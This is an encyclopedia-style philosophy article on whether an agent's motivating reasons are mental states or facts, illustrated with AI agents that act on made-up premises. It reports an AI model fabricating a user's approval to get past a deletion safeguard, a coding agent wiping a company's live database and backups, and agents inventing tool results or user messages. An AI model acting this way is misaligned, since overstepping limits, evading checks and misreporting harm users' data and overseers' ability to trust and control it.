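# Are an agent's reasons mental states or facts? The dispute over motivating reasons, and AI systems that act on false premises

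## Three kinds of reason, and an AI agent that deletes a file

In the philosophy of action, a motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. A woman leaves a party at half past ten because the last train goes at eleven. If a friend asks why she is going, she will mention the train. Philosophers disagree about whether her reason is her mental state of believing that the train goes at eleven, or what she believes about the timetable. As long as she is right, the two answers can seem equivalent. The difference is clearer if the timetable has changed and no train goes at eleven, because she still has the belief but what she believes is false.

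The current debate goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", and philosophers have mostly used human examples in it. AI systems that carry out tasks on computers now provide another kind of example, because they sometimes act on statements they have made up.

### Favouring, motivating and explaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the question each answers: what favours an action, what the agent acted on, and what explains the action.

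A normative reason is something that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Most philosophers hold that only facts can be normative reasons. If Sunday will be wet, fine weather is no reason to visit the Isle of Wight that day, however firmly the visitor expects sunshine. On the simplest version of this view, a fact can be a reason even if nobody knows it. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping your light switch will, by a freak coincidence, cause a flash in your neighbour's house and burn him badly. This seems to count against flipping the switch, even though you could not have foreseen it. Some philosophers find that hard to accept and hold that only facts the agent knows or could find out can be reasons. Others keep the simple view and add "subjective" reasons, which are things a person believes that would make the action sensible if they were true.

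A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. It can also be a normative reason. In an example from Alvarez (2008), the fact that someone needs iron both favours eating more spinach and motivates her to eat it. But an agent's motivating reason can differ from the good reason for her action. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, but a corrupt finance minister introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but it isn't the reason she acted on.

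Explanatory reasons are the widest class, since they include anything that explains why an action happened, even things the agent never considered. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. His oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not a consideration he acted on. Sandis adds that he would be acting on it if he went to see his doctor because he kept oversleeping.

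The encyclopedia uses Othello to illustrate all three kinds of reason. In Shakespeare's play, Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her, though she has been faithful throughout. There was no normative reason for the killing (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder), because the infidelity that was supposed to favour it never happened. Something still moved Othello to kill her, and he would have said it was that she had been unfaithful. But the fact that he believed she had been unfaithful is what explains the killing, and an audience that knows Desdemona is innocent can use that fact to make sense of what he does.

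Philosophers who use "motivating reason" in this way leave out Othello's jealousy and his wish for revenge, although both plainly helped move him to act. His reason, in this sense, is the thought on which both rest. People also rarely act on a single consideration. Someone who vacuums the house at dawn because there will be no time later is also relying on the house needing it today. When people name "the" reason for an action, they usually pick one of several considerations that were all needed.

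### The dispute, and why false beliefs matter to it

Psychologism holds that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent, typically a belief and a desire. Non-psychologism holds that they are the facts or propositions the agent believes, usually about the world outside the agent's mind.

Othello is a problem for both views. If motivating reasons are facts, Desdemona's infidelity could not have been his reason, because she was not unfaithful. A defender of that view has to say either that Othello acted for no reason, which sounds wrong given that he agonised over the matter for two acts, or that something false can be a reason. Psychologism avoids this problem because Othello did believe she was unfaithful. But he was thinking about Desdemona and what he thought she had done, not about his own mind, so he would hardly recognise a state of his mind as his reason. Psychologism also cannot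 limit this answer to people who are mistaken. The woman at the party has the same kind of mental state whether or not the train runs, so her reason would be that state even when she is right.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. On its own it can only write. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a file system, a database or an email account, and let it use them repeatedly. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" in carrying out a task, whereas a simpler program would follow a fixed script. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

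Suppose a user wants more disk space. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, passes it the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model writes a command that lists the largest files. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model then writes another command, and the process repeats until the job is done or the model writes a question to the user. The model has access to the disk only through what the tools return. Its own earlier sentences also stay in the text, next to the tool results, and later steps build on both. If the model writes at step four that a file is a duplicate, that sentence is part of the input from which it produces the command at step five.

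Engineers sometimes describe this loop in terms of belief. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a system that cannot observe the true state of its environment and must keep a "belief state" $b_t$, its picture of that environment at step $t$. Given a goal $g$, the agent forms a plan $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$ and turns the plan into an action $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. It then uses the result of the action to form its next belief state. By construction, everything the agent does depends on $b_t$, so a mistake there can spread through many later steps. "Belief" is a technical term here, and its use leaves open whether anything in a language model is a belief in the sense in which Othello had one.

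Explanatory reasons for what such a system does are easy to find. Sandis notes that a robot's programming and surroundings will together explain its behaviour. He asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

### Hallucinated premises

People who work on language models use "hallucination" for confident statements that a model produces without a proper basis. Lin and colleagues report a common division between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. A narrower notion is more useful for questions about reasons. A hallucinated premise is a statement that a language model produces without support in its input or in fact-tracking recall, and then relies on. Fact-tracking recall covers the many things that a model can reproduce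 from training, such as the capital of France, and that it gets right because its training text did.

A premise can meet this definition and still be true, since a model that makes up a file's age may happen to get it right. The definition also excludes many false premises. If a tool returns a wrong figure and the model uses it, the premise is false but the input supports it.

Developers already sort agents' errors along similar lines. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, has one label for inventing a state of affairs (writing that a file exists when it does not) and another for claiming an action that is not in the record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores "input hallucination", which covers inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages.

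### The backup cases

The five cases below are invented. In each, a user asks an AI agent to free disk space on a company's server. The agent finds an old copy of the customer database, writes "last night's backup completed", and deletes the copy.

- Case A. Before writing the sentence, the agent read the log of last night's backup. The log recorded success, and it was correct.
- Case B. The agent read the log, and the log recorded success, but it was wrong. The backup had failed.
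- Case C. The agent read no log. It made the claim up, and the claim is false.
- Case D. The agent read no log and made the claim up. As it happens, the backup had completed.
- Case E. Everything is as in C, except that evidence from inside the model suggests that it represents the backup as unconfirmed.

Recall from training cannot support the claim in C, D or E, because no training text could have covered last night's events on one company's server. If the agent relied on the claim in those three cases, its premise was therefore hallucinated. The agent plausibly did rely on it, since the model produced the delete command from a text that already contained the sentence, but that order alone does not prove that the sentence made a difference. Ordinary verbs like "read" and "made up" describe what is in the record of the run, and they do not settle whether the agent believed anything.

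Cases A and B differ only in the state of the backup, and the agent has the same log entry in both. C and D differ in the same way, but without the log. A and D have the same sentence, the same deletion and the same intact backup, and differ only in where the sentence came from. A user who saw only the final message could not tell any of the five cases apart. According to *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), language models in general answer in the same fluent manner whether they are retrieving something or guessing.

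*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports an experiment with situations close to case B. The researchers gave agents built on four language models 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and deliberately made tools fail. Across 2,100 such runs, between 6% and 26%, depending on the model, ended with the agent asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was highest, at 38%, when tools returned plausible but incomplete data. In one run a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the right answer was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds on it. The parallel with B is imperfect, because some of these agents could perhaps have noticed the gap, while a log that simply records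 success contains no sign of trouble.

Their results also bear on C. When the operating system refused access to a file outright, agents mostly admitted failure (78% of runs), but in 15% they still asserted an answer that was wrong or had no support. Anthropic describes a purer instance from its monitoring of Fable 5.1 in internal use. The model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it had invented, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic puts erratic behaviour of this general sort at under 0.001% of the model outputs it monitored, so C is rare in that setting.

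In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database and the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting stored data, which turned out to belong to the live system. The hosting company later restored the data. When the founder demanded an explanation, the agent wrote: "I guessed instead of verifying." That sounds like a confession to something close to C, but it is weak evidence about what steered the deletion, because the model produced it afterwards, in reply to an angry customer.

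Case E needs a different kind of evidence. A language model computes large arrays of numbers as it generates text, and researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to extract information from them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports probes that detect whether a model is working from corrupted input, including errors that the model's stated confidence does not reflect. The paper also cautions that detecting such a state is not the same as predicting the model's behaviour. In Case E, such a probe indicates "unconfirmed" while the agent writes "completed".

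C and E can be very hard to tell apart without a probe. In another incident that Anthropic describes, a safety check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 passed the check by attributing to the user a sentence the user had never written, "Bypass limit for deletes please". The experiment it was running needed the computing power that the deletion would free. The model may have hallucinated the approval and then relied on it, or it may have made up the quotation just to get past the check. Anthropic lists the incident among cases of working around safeguards, which favours the second reading, but its description of what happened fits either.

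## The view that reasons are mental states

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein held that giving someone's reason for an action was not giving its cause. Davidson argued that it was. His argument needed an account of what a reason is, and the one he gave became the standard source for psychologism. The paper is now the opening essay of his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

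### Davidson's primary reason

On Davidson's account, a reason explains an action only if it shows something the agent saw, or thought she saw, in the action. Saying that the action appealed to her isn't enough, because it leaves out what appealed to her about it. So anyone who acts for a reason has what he calls a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair of attitude and belief the primary reason for the action.

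"Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, lifelong traits and passing fancies. An agent can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally gives in without ever having thought it a good idea.

The woman who leaves the party at half past ten wants to get home tonight, so she has a pro attitude towards actions that will get her home, and she believes that leaving now is one of them. Those two states are her primary reason. Her belief that the last train goes at eleven isn't part of it, although it is why she thinks that leaving now will get her home. Davidson allows for people giving reasons of other kinds. He claims only that such a reason explains an action if we can see, at least in outline, how to construct a primary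 reason from it. When she mentions the train, her friend can easily do that without being told that she wants to get home.

Davidson then makes the definition more exact. $R$ is a primary reason for an action $A$ under a description $d$ only if $R$ consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that $A$, under $d$, has that property. He includes descriptions because an action can have effects the agent doesn't know about. In his example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On his view, he has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. Wanting the light on was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. Similarly, if the woman's departure wakes her host's baby, her wish to get home is her reason for leaving, but not for waking the baby.

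### Smith's formula

Michael Smith gave a more precise version in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and Sinhababu (2008) quotes and discusses it in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*. Here φ and ψ stand for things an agent might do. At a time $t$, $R$ is a motivating reason for her to φ if and only if, for some ψ, $R$ consists of her desire to ψ and her belief that she would ψ if she φ'd, and the desire and belief are "appropriately related".

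For the woman at the party, φ is leaving now and ψ is getting home tonight. The last phrase of the formula requires her to have connected the desire and the belief. Suppose she wants to get home and believes that leaving now would get her there, but she is so deep in conversation that she hasn't connected the two. On Smith's formula, she does not yet have a motivating reason to leave.

Davidson gives only a necessary condition for a primary reason, while Smith gives one that is both necessary and sufficient. Smith also narrows the pro attitude to a desire and makes the belief explicitly about means and ends. Sinhababu points out that always requiring such a belief is awkward when someone moves his hand simply because he wants to move it, since he would have to believe that if he moved his hand, he would move his hand. It is hard to see what that belief adds to the explanation, and Sinhababu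 prefers a formulation that leaves open whether desire alone can sometimes be enough.

Others have doubted that a desire is needed. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, thinks that reasons are psychological states, but argues that believing you ought to do something can make it reasonable to do it without help from any desire. Psychologism requires only that the reason be some mental state, so a philosopher can accept it and still reject the theory, usually called Humean after David Hume, that all motivation needs a desire.

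### What the arguments for psychologism establish

Both definitions include the idea that action needs an end and some view of how to reach it. Gibbons gives the example of running out of milk. If you know that you have run out, then it is a fact that you have and you believe it, but this isn't enough to make you go to the shop, because you may not want any more. Smith turned the idea into an argument, which Gibbons sets out in three steps. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit. And to be in such a state is to desire something.

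Smith explains the metaphor of fit by how beliefs and desires respond to evidence. If the woman sees that she is still at the party, any belief that she is at home will tend to disappear, but a desire to be at home will tend to persist and dispose her to get there. Gibbons doubts that this explanation works in general. If someone hopes that his team won last night and then hears that it lost, he stops hoping and does nothing to bring about a win.

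Even if Smith can repair the account, the argument shows only that having a motivating reason involves having a desire, not that the desire is the reason. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, notes that Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of psychologism, agrees that desire has to be part of whatever leads to an action. But Dancy denies that the desire is what motivates the action.

Another argument starts from ignorance. Gibbons discusses Smith's example in which Smith wants to buy a Picasso and is standing in front of one without knowing it. If he bought the painting without knowing, and didn't like it for any other reason, the fact that it was a Picasso could not make sense of the purchase. Bernard Williams makes a related point in *Internal and external reasons* with Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors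 were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose the family tradition did give him a reason to join. Williams argues that this alone could never explain anything Owen did, even if he joined. The explanation would also need some psychological link, and the obvious candidate is Owen's belief that the tradition is a reason.

This argument correctly shows that a timetable the woman has never heard of cannot be why she leaves. But needing a belief in order to act on something is different from acting on the belief. Cunningham, in *The Matter of Motivating Reasons*, describes how opponents of psychologism handle the point. Cassidy doesn't feel like meeting an acquaintance for dinner, but she intends to go because she promised. She must believe that she promised and have some attitude in favour of keeping promises. On their view, these states enable the promise to be her reason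 but are not themselves the reason, much as a phone signal makes a conversation possible without being part of what the callers say.

Davidson's causal argument gives stronger support to the claim that reasons are mental states. He noticed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The woman may want to get home and know that leaving now will get her there, yet leave because the man beside her won't stop talking. In Davidson's example, a man wants to lose weight, thinks exercise will help, and exercises. Davidson argues that we can say the man exercises because of this desire and belief only if they caused him to exercise. If a reason is what causes an action, it must be something that can be a cause. The belief that the train leaves at eleven is a more promising candidate than the proposition that it does, particularly when the proposition is false.

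Some philosophers objected that beliefs and desires can't cause actions, because they are states and only events are causes. Davidson replied that people often cite states as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He added that the start of a state is an event. For example, a driver signals when he notices his turn coming up. Others objected that causation requires laws, and that no strict law links wanting something with doing it. Davidson agreed that there was no such law but thought none was needed. A hurricane can cause a catastrophe even though no law of nature mentions hurricanes or catastrophes. He held that some law must cover the two events under some description, which for actions might be neurological.

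I think these replies succeed in showing that states can be causes.

The weaker step is the assumption that the reason must be the cause. An opponent can say that the woman's belief and desire caused her to leave, and that her reason was what she believed. The difference between the reason she acted on and one she merely had then depends on which of her beliefs caused her to leave, so Davidson's challenge can be answered without treating reasons as mental states. The backup cases need the same sort of causal evidence to settle whether the deletion depended on the agent's claim. In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Stout (2004) points out a more basic assumption, that only the state of believing, and never what the agent believes, can figure in the causal explanation of an action.

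Psychologism also seems to gain support from the fact that an action has the same kind of explanation whether or not the agent is right. Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it. Williams says that the truth or falsity of the man's belief cannot alter the form of the explanation. Davidson similarly says that when a man treads on your toes because he thinks you trod on his, his belief explains what he did whether or not it is true. If the belief explains the action when the agent is wrong, it is natural to say that it also explains the action when he is right.

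The argument supports psychologism only if we assume that the motivating reason is whatever explains the action, and the Othello example gave grounds for distinguishing the two. It also doesn't favour states over propositions, because the drinker believes the same proposition, that the bottle contains gin, whatever is in the bottle. At most, the argument is a problem for the view that only a fact can be a motivating reason. Williams, who doesn't use the case to defend psychologism, concludes that the man has no reason to drink the stuff, although he thinks he does, and that he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

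Gibbons argues that good reasons are the things that make actions reasonable, and that what is reasonable for you depends on your perspective. It is reasonable for Smith to walk past the Picasso he doesn't recognise because he has no interest in the painting in front of him. If reasons are to make actions reasonable, they had better be parts of the agent's perspective, such as beliefs. Gibbons compares this with inference. Someone who believes $p$, and believes that if $p$ then $q$, can reasonably come to believe $q$. If something is wrong with her conclusion, the fault lies in the beliefs she started from.

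The comparison supports psychologism less than it seems to. The step to $q$ is good because of how the propositions are related, and the person who takes it is reasoning from $p$. An opponent can accept that $p$ makes nothing reasonable for her until she believes it, and still say that her reason is $p$. Gibbons's argument also goes further than most defenders of psychologism want, because it applies to normative reasons too. The more common view is that normative reasons are facts and motivating reasons are mental states. Mitova's *Clearing space for extreme psychologism about reasons* calls this the "Standard Story" and argues that treating the two sorts of reason as different kinds of entity is a mistake.

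### How much of the dispute is about words

In a footnote to *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith later accepted that the considerations an agent attends to are in a sense motivating. When an agent helps someone because that person is in need, the need is in the foreground of the agent's thinking, while the desire and belief that cause the action are in the background. But Smith says that the foreground considerations motivate only because of their relation to the background states. He therefore regards the view that motivating reasons are considerations as an "addendum" to his own. He adds that some agents act without being able to deliberate and so have no foreground considerations, but we still need their desires and beliefs to explain what they do.

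Dancy seems able to accept all of this except the use of the word "reason". Darwall made much the same point in 2003, when he said that Smith uses "motivating reason" for the states that explain behaviour as directed at a goal, while Dancy uses it for what the agent took to favour the action. Cunningham applies David Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Both sides accept that certain psychological states cause the action and that the agent treats some consideration as favouring it. Without the phrase "the reason", Cunningham can find no obvious sentence about the agent's psychology that one side affirms and the other denies. He thinks there is a related, real disagreement about the nature of rationality, and that the psychologistic view of rationality is false.

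Darwall also thinks that a desire and a means-end belief may not be enough to explain behaviour as an action, because behaviour can be directed at a goal, in a broad sense, without being done for a reason. He would add to the explanation that the agent takes something to be a reason. Smith counts it as an advantage that his account covers agents who cannot deliberate, but Darwall sees that breadth as a sign that the account has missed what is distinctive about acting for a reason.

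### The state of believing and the fact that one believes

The woman's believing that the train goes at eleven is a state she is in, just as being cracked is a state of a plate. That she believes it is a fact about her. Davidson and Smith identify reasons with mental states, but a variant of psychologism identifies them with psychological facts. This variant appeals to anyone who accepts Dancy's normative constraint, which requires that a motivating reason be the sort of thing that could also be a good reason. Critics say that a state cannot meet this requirement, whereas a fact about someone's mind can clearly favour an action.

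But people seldom act on facts about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Hyman's example of a man who goes to see his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him. This man's reason is a fact about his own mind, since he has noticed his conviction and takes it as a sign that he may be ill. If someone with the same conviction moves to another town instead, his reason, as he sees it, is that agents are after him, not that he believes they are.

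New evidence would affect the two men differently. If the first man got proof that agents really were following him, he would still have the conviction, but he would lose his reason for seeing a doctor about it. The same proof would make the second man more sure of his decision to move. On the psychological-fact view, each man's reason is the fact that he is convinced he is being followed, so the view misses this difference. It also describes the woman at the party as acting, like the first man, on a discovery about what she believes, when she is thinking about a train.

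Defenders of the version on which reasons are states can tell these cases apart. Cunningham gives the example of a religious ascetic who punishes himself because he has a certain sexual desire. A defender of psychologism can say that the ascetic's reason consists of his belief that he has the desire and a further desire not to have such desires. Similarly, the man who sees his doctor acts from a belief about his own conviction, and the man who moves town acts from a belief about the security services. Hyman's example is therefore a stronger objection to the psychological-fact view than to Davidson's or Smith's. Defenders of their view still have to explain why the state is the reason when the agent, asked for her reason, talks about the train.

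The encyclopedia says that psychologism was once the dominant view in the theory of action, and its 2024 revision calls it a minority view. Besides Davidson, Smith and Gibbons, it lists R. Jay Wallace, James Pryor and John Turri as defenders. The view still has new advocates. *How to be psychologistic about motivating but not about normative reasons* argues that motivating reasons, in the sense used by causal theories like Davidson's, can be psychological even if agents act for normative reasons that are not psychological. Freitag's *Reasons and ‘because’* (2024) starts its defense of psychologism from the observation its critics rely on most, which is that people who give their reasons are usually talking about the world.

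## The view that reasons are what the agent believes

Critics of psychologism take what people say about their reasons as evidence of what those reasons are. They also use Jonathan Dancy's argument that psychologism makes it impossible to act for a good reason.

### The argument from deliberation and reason-giving

Maria Alvarez imagines deciding whether to give her cousin some money. What moves her to give it is that he needs it. If her reason were her believing that he needs it, she argues, her deliberation would concern her own state of mind, but it actually concerns his finances. Dancy similarly points out that when people say why they are doing something, they often mention a state of affairs without mentioning any state of their own.

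In *Reasons and ‘because’*, Freitag turns these remarks into an explicit argument. His example is Mary, who says "I go to London because John is there".

1. Mary is concerned with the proposition that John is in London.
2. The reason Mary gives is the proposition she is concerned with.
3. Mary's motivating reason is the reason she gives.

It follows that her motivating reason is the proposition that John is in London. Freitag uses "proposition" loosely here to include facts and states of affairs.

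Freitag accepts the first premise, which states what Mary is thinking about. He also accepts the third, provided Mary is sincere. If she were using John as an excuse to see Joan, the mistake would be about which person moved her to go, not about whether reasons are mental states. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which non-psychologists seldom defend. Freitag thinks they assume that when Mary gives a reason, she reports a relation between a fact and her action: John's being in London explains her going, or motivates it, or speaks in favour of it. If so, the fact she cites is the reason she gives.

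### Freitag's reply

Freitag tests this view against a case in which Mary does report an explanation. After a lecture on neurophysiology, she says "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired". If she then learns that they haven't fired, she drops that explanation and looks for another, but she still intends to go.

Suppose that Mary is packing because Julie told her she had seen John on Piccadilly. Mary then hears that Julie had mistaken another man, Jim, for John. She unpacks, rather than carrying her bag to the station and wondering why she is going. Even if she learned only that John has a double, so that Julie might have been wrong, she would be less willing to make the trip. Freitag concludes that Mary was showing what her intention rested on, not offering a hypothesis about it.

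Freitag's own account starts from the idea that a sincere speaker both asserts a proposition and expresses a state of mind. When Mary says "John is there", she asserts something about John and expresses a belief. When she says "I'll go to London", she expresses an intention. In an explanation, "because" joins two propositions into one larger claim. But when Mary gives a reason, he holds, she uses "because" to link the belief and the intention she is expressing. She thereby expresses that her intention rests on her belief, without asserting that it does or needing to think about her belief at all.

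Freitag then assumes that the reason someone gives is whatever "because" links to the intention, which on his account is the belief. He replaces the second premise with the claim that the reason Mary gives is her belief in the proposition she is concerned with. Together with the other two premises, this claim implies psychologism. Mary talks only about John because that is how a person expresses a belief about John.

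This reply is partly right, since Mary's thinking about John doesn't by itself settle what her reason is, and the second premise needs its own defence.

The case against that premise is weaker. Freitag treats explaining, motivating and speaking in favour alike, but they differ once Mary learns that John isn't there. Suppose she meant that John's being in London spoke in favour of going. She now thinks nothing speaks in favour of it, so she drops the plan and unpacks, as Freitag says a rational person would. His test counts against the idea that Mary was explaining her intention, but not against the idea that she was saying what favoured the trip, which is closer to what Alvarez and Dancy have in mind.

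Non-psychologists can also resist the positive step, from what Mary expresses to what her reason is. They agree that her intention depends on her belief. Freitag quotes Dancy as saying that without the believing, the agent would not have acted, or would have acted for another reason. So the dependence can't decide between the two views, and the argument has to rest on the assumption about "because". Someone who says "this number is even, because it ends in 4" holds one belief on the basis of another, and on Freitag's account she uses "because" to link the two. Yet, as in Gibbons's comparison with inference, she is reasoning from what she believes, that the number ends in 4. A non-psychologist can say that Mary also reasons from what she believes.

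Freitag adds in a note that reasons can be stronger or weaker, as when Mary's reason seems to weaken after she hears about the double, and that his opponents will find this hard to explain. They can answer that John's presence, if he is there, favours the trip as much as before, but Mary is less sure that he is there and gives his presence less weight.

Freitag then turns to what other people say about Mary, such as her acquaintance Marty's statement "Mary goes to London because John is there". Here Freitag agrees that Marty is reporting a relation between a fact and an action, but he denies that the fact has to be Mary's reason. Suppose John is in London and wants Mary to come, but she only cares about seeing Joan. He hides his presence and gets Julie to convince Mary that Joan is in town. Marty's sentence is true, because John's being in London led to Mary's trip, but Mary doesn't even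 believe that he is there. In a stranger case, John is a scientific genius who can control Mary's neurons once he is back in London, and he makes her form the intention to go where he is. Marty's sentence is true again, but Mary has no reason for going. A listener may guess Mary's reason from the context, but Freitag thinks that to state it outright, Marty would have to say that she goes because she believes John is there.

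These cases show that "she did it because $p$" can be true when $p$ wasn't her reason. But the sentence Freitag prefers has the same weakness. Suppose Mary dreads meeting John, and her belief that he is in London upsets her so much that she boards the wrong train and ends up there. She goes to London because she believes John is there, but the belief is not her reason for going. "Mary's reason for going is that John is there" does state a reason. It is false in both of Freitag's cases, as it should be, and it seems to identify her reason with something about John. Freitag, following James Pryor, replies that "is" here only specifies the content of the belief that is her reason. That reading is possible, but the stories about Marty don't support it over the plainer one.

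Cunningham offers an argument from deliberation that doesn't depend on how people use "because". His target is philosophers who reach psychologism by arguing that a mistaken agent can act rationally, and must therefore be acting for a reason. Cunningham argues that they have to treat rational action as a response to the agent's own mental states, which make it incoherent for her not to act. But he thinks that people respond to a requirement, in the relevant sense, only if they are aware of what creates it and see it as doing so. When Cassidy asks herself why she ought to go to the dinner, she answers that she promised, not that she believes she promised. There would be something perverse about visiting a sick relative partly because he is a relative and partly because staying at home would be incoherent given one's beliefs.

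This avoids Freitag's point about language, but it has a limited target. Cunningham mentions another view, on which acting rationally consists in functioning properly as a rational agent and need not involve responding to any requirement. A defender of psychologism could adopt this view and accept everything he says about Cassidy. But she would need a different argument for psychologism, such as Davidson's causal one, because on this view a mistaken person could act rationally without acting for a reason.

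### The normative constraint

Dancy's other argument starts from his normative constraint and doesn't depend on what people think about when they deliberate. The constraint, as stated in *Practical Reality* (2000), requires that a motivating reason be "capable of being among the reasons in favour of so acting". Lord (2008), in *Dancy on Acting for the Right Reason*, connects it with the truism that people can do the right thing for the right reason. Dancy also holds the converse, that every normative reason must be the sort of thing that could motivate someone.

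The argument against psychologism is that it implies nobody ever acts for a good reason. The fact that the last train goes at eleven favours leaving the party at half past ten. If the woman leaves for a good reason, that fact should be the reason for which she leaves. According to psychologism, however, her reason is a belief and a desire. Normative reasons are facts, and a mental state is not a fact, so her reason does not favour leaving. The same holds for every other agent.

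Dancy takes this to be the main objection to psychologism. In *Two Ways of Explaining Actions* (2010), he says the reasons for which we act must be real, or perhaps only supposed, states of the world, since otherwise we can't make sense of acting for a good reason. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, defends a similar constraint as close to a platitude and thinks psychologism's failure to meet it is decisive.

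Saying that the woman's reason is the fact that she has the belief, rather than the belief itself, does little to help, because the time of the train is what favours leaving.

A defender of psychologism could instead deny that normative reasons are facts. *Clearing space for extreme psychologism about reasons* argues that the view that normative and motivating reasons are both psychological states deserves a proper hearing. This view satisfies the constraint, but it has the drawback that nothing would count against flipping the switch in Thomson's light-switch example, because nobody has the freak coincidence in mind.

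In *No reason for identity*, Susanne Mantel questions a different step, which she calls the Identity Thesis. According to this thesis, when an agent acts for a normative reason, that reason is identical with one of her motivating reasons. Mantel finds no convincing argument for it. She thinks the motivating reason can represent the normative reason without being the same thing. On her view, the woman at the party acts for a good reason if what motivates her corresponds to the fact that favours leaving.

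Correspondence alone would be too weak, since it could happen by luck. Mantel's *Determined by Reasons* (2018) therefore adds that the action must show a competence with three parts. In her example, as Clayton Littlejohn's review presents it, Agnes butters the toast because she promised to make breakfast. She has to be good at forming accurate beliefs about such things as promises, at being moved to do what they favour, and at doing what she is moved to do. The requirement is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who thinks that he could kill someone by letting go of the rope and is so unnerved by the thought that he lets go.

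Mantel's reply shows that the truism is weaker than the constraint. People do act for good reasons, and this requires a non-accidental connection between what moves them and what favours the action. Identity would provide that connection, but accurate representation combined with competence might too. Ordinary language seems to support identity. Littlejohn thinks "Agnes acted for a good reason" and "Agnes acted for a reason and it was a good one" convey the same information, and the second sentence suggests that one thing is both her reason and good.

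A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that there are two sorts of reason whose relation needs explaining. If Paul is hungry, you might give him something to eat for that reason. A cruel person might eat a sandwich in front of him for exactly the same reason. It would be odd to say that the two reasons differ in kind just because one person behaves badly. Mantel can accept this, since both people act on the consideration that Paul is hungry, but only you do what the corresponding fact favours.

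This reply may not save psychologism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could mean two things. If the motivating reason is the content of a belief, it can correspond to a fact, but the reply abandons psychologism, because the content of a belief is not a mental state. The woman believes that the train goes at eleven. Her host can believe the same thing, and it would be true or false even if neither of them had ever thought about it. If the motivating reason is the state of believing, the reply does defend psychologism, but according to the encyclopedia it is unclear how calling such a state a good reason engages with Dancy's objection.

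Mantel's book takes the first option. She calls motivating reasons part of our mental life, but she means that they are the contents of mental states. Someone who prefers the second can still borrow her idea. Without calling the state itself a good reason, he can say that a person acts for a good reason when she is moved by a state that competently represents one. This answers the charge that, on his view, nobody ever acts for a good reason. But he has to give up the natural thought that what moved the woman is the very thing that favoured leaving, and the two sides disagree about how much that matters. The normative constraint is therefore a real difficulty for psychologism but not a refutation of it.

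### What non-psychologists leave for belief to do

In Cassidy's case, non-psychologists say that her belief only enables the promise to be her reason. Dancy puts this in terms of explanation. The timetable could not explain why the woman left without her belief about the train, but he calls that belief an enabling condition of the explanation rather than part of it.

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, helps make this more precise. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Her liking lilies would justify buying them, and so would her appreciating flowers of any kind. Both may be true, though he may be acting on only one of them. On the view Butterfill calls Mentalist, the belief he acts on determines which one. What he believes justifies the purchase, and because he believes it, citing that justification explains why he bought the lilies. The belief picks out the reason but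 is not itself the reason, which fits well with what Dancy says.

Butterfill contrasts this with a Teleologist view, which he finds in Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout. It gives belief an even smaller role, because the agent's state of mind doesn't determine his reasons. In the simplest version, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if the mechanism that produced his action is designed to achieve his purpose only on condition that she likes them. Butterfill thinks each side is right about some actions. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without any view about whether this will get him there in time or make the driver wait. When people are aware of their reasons as reasons, he argues, their actions need a different kind of explanation.

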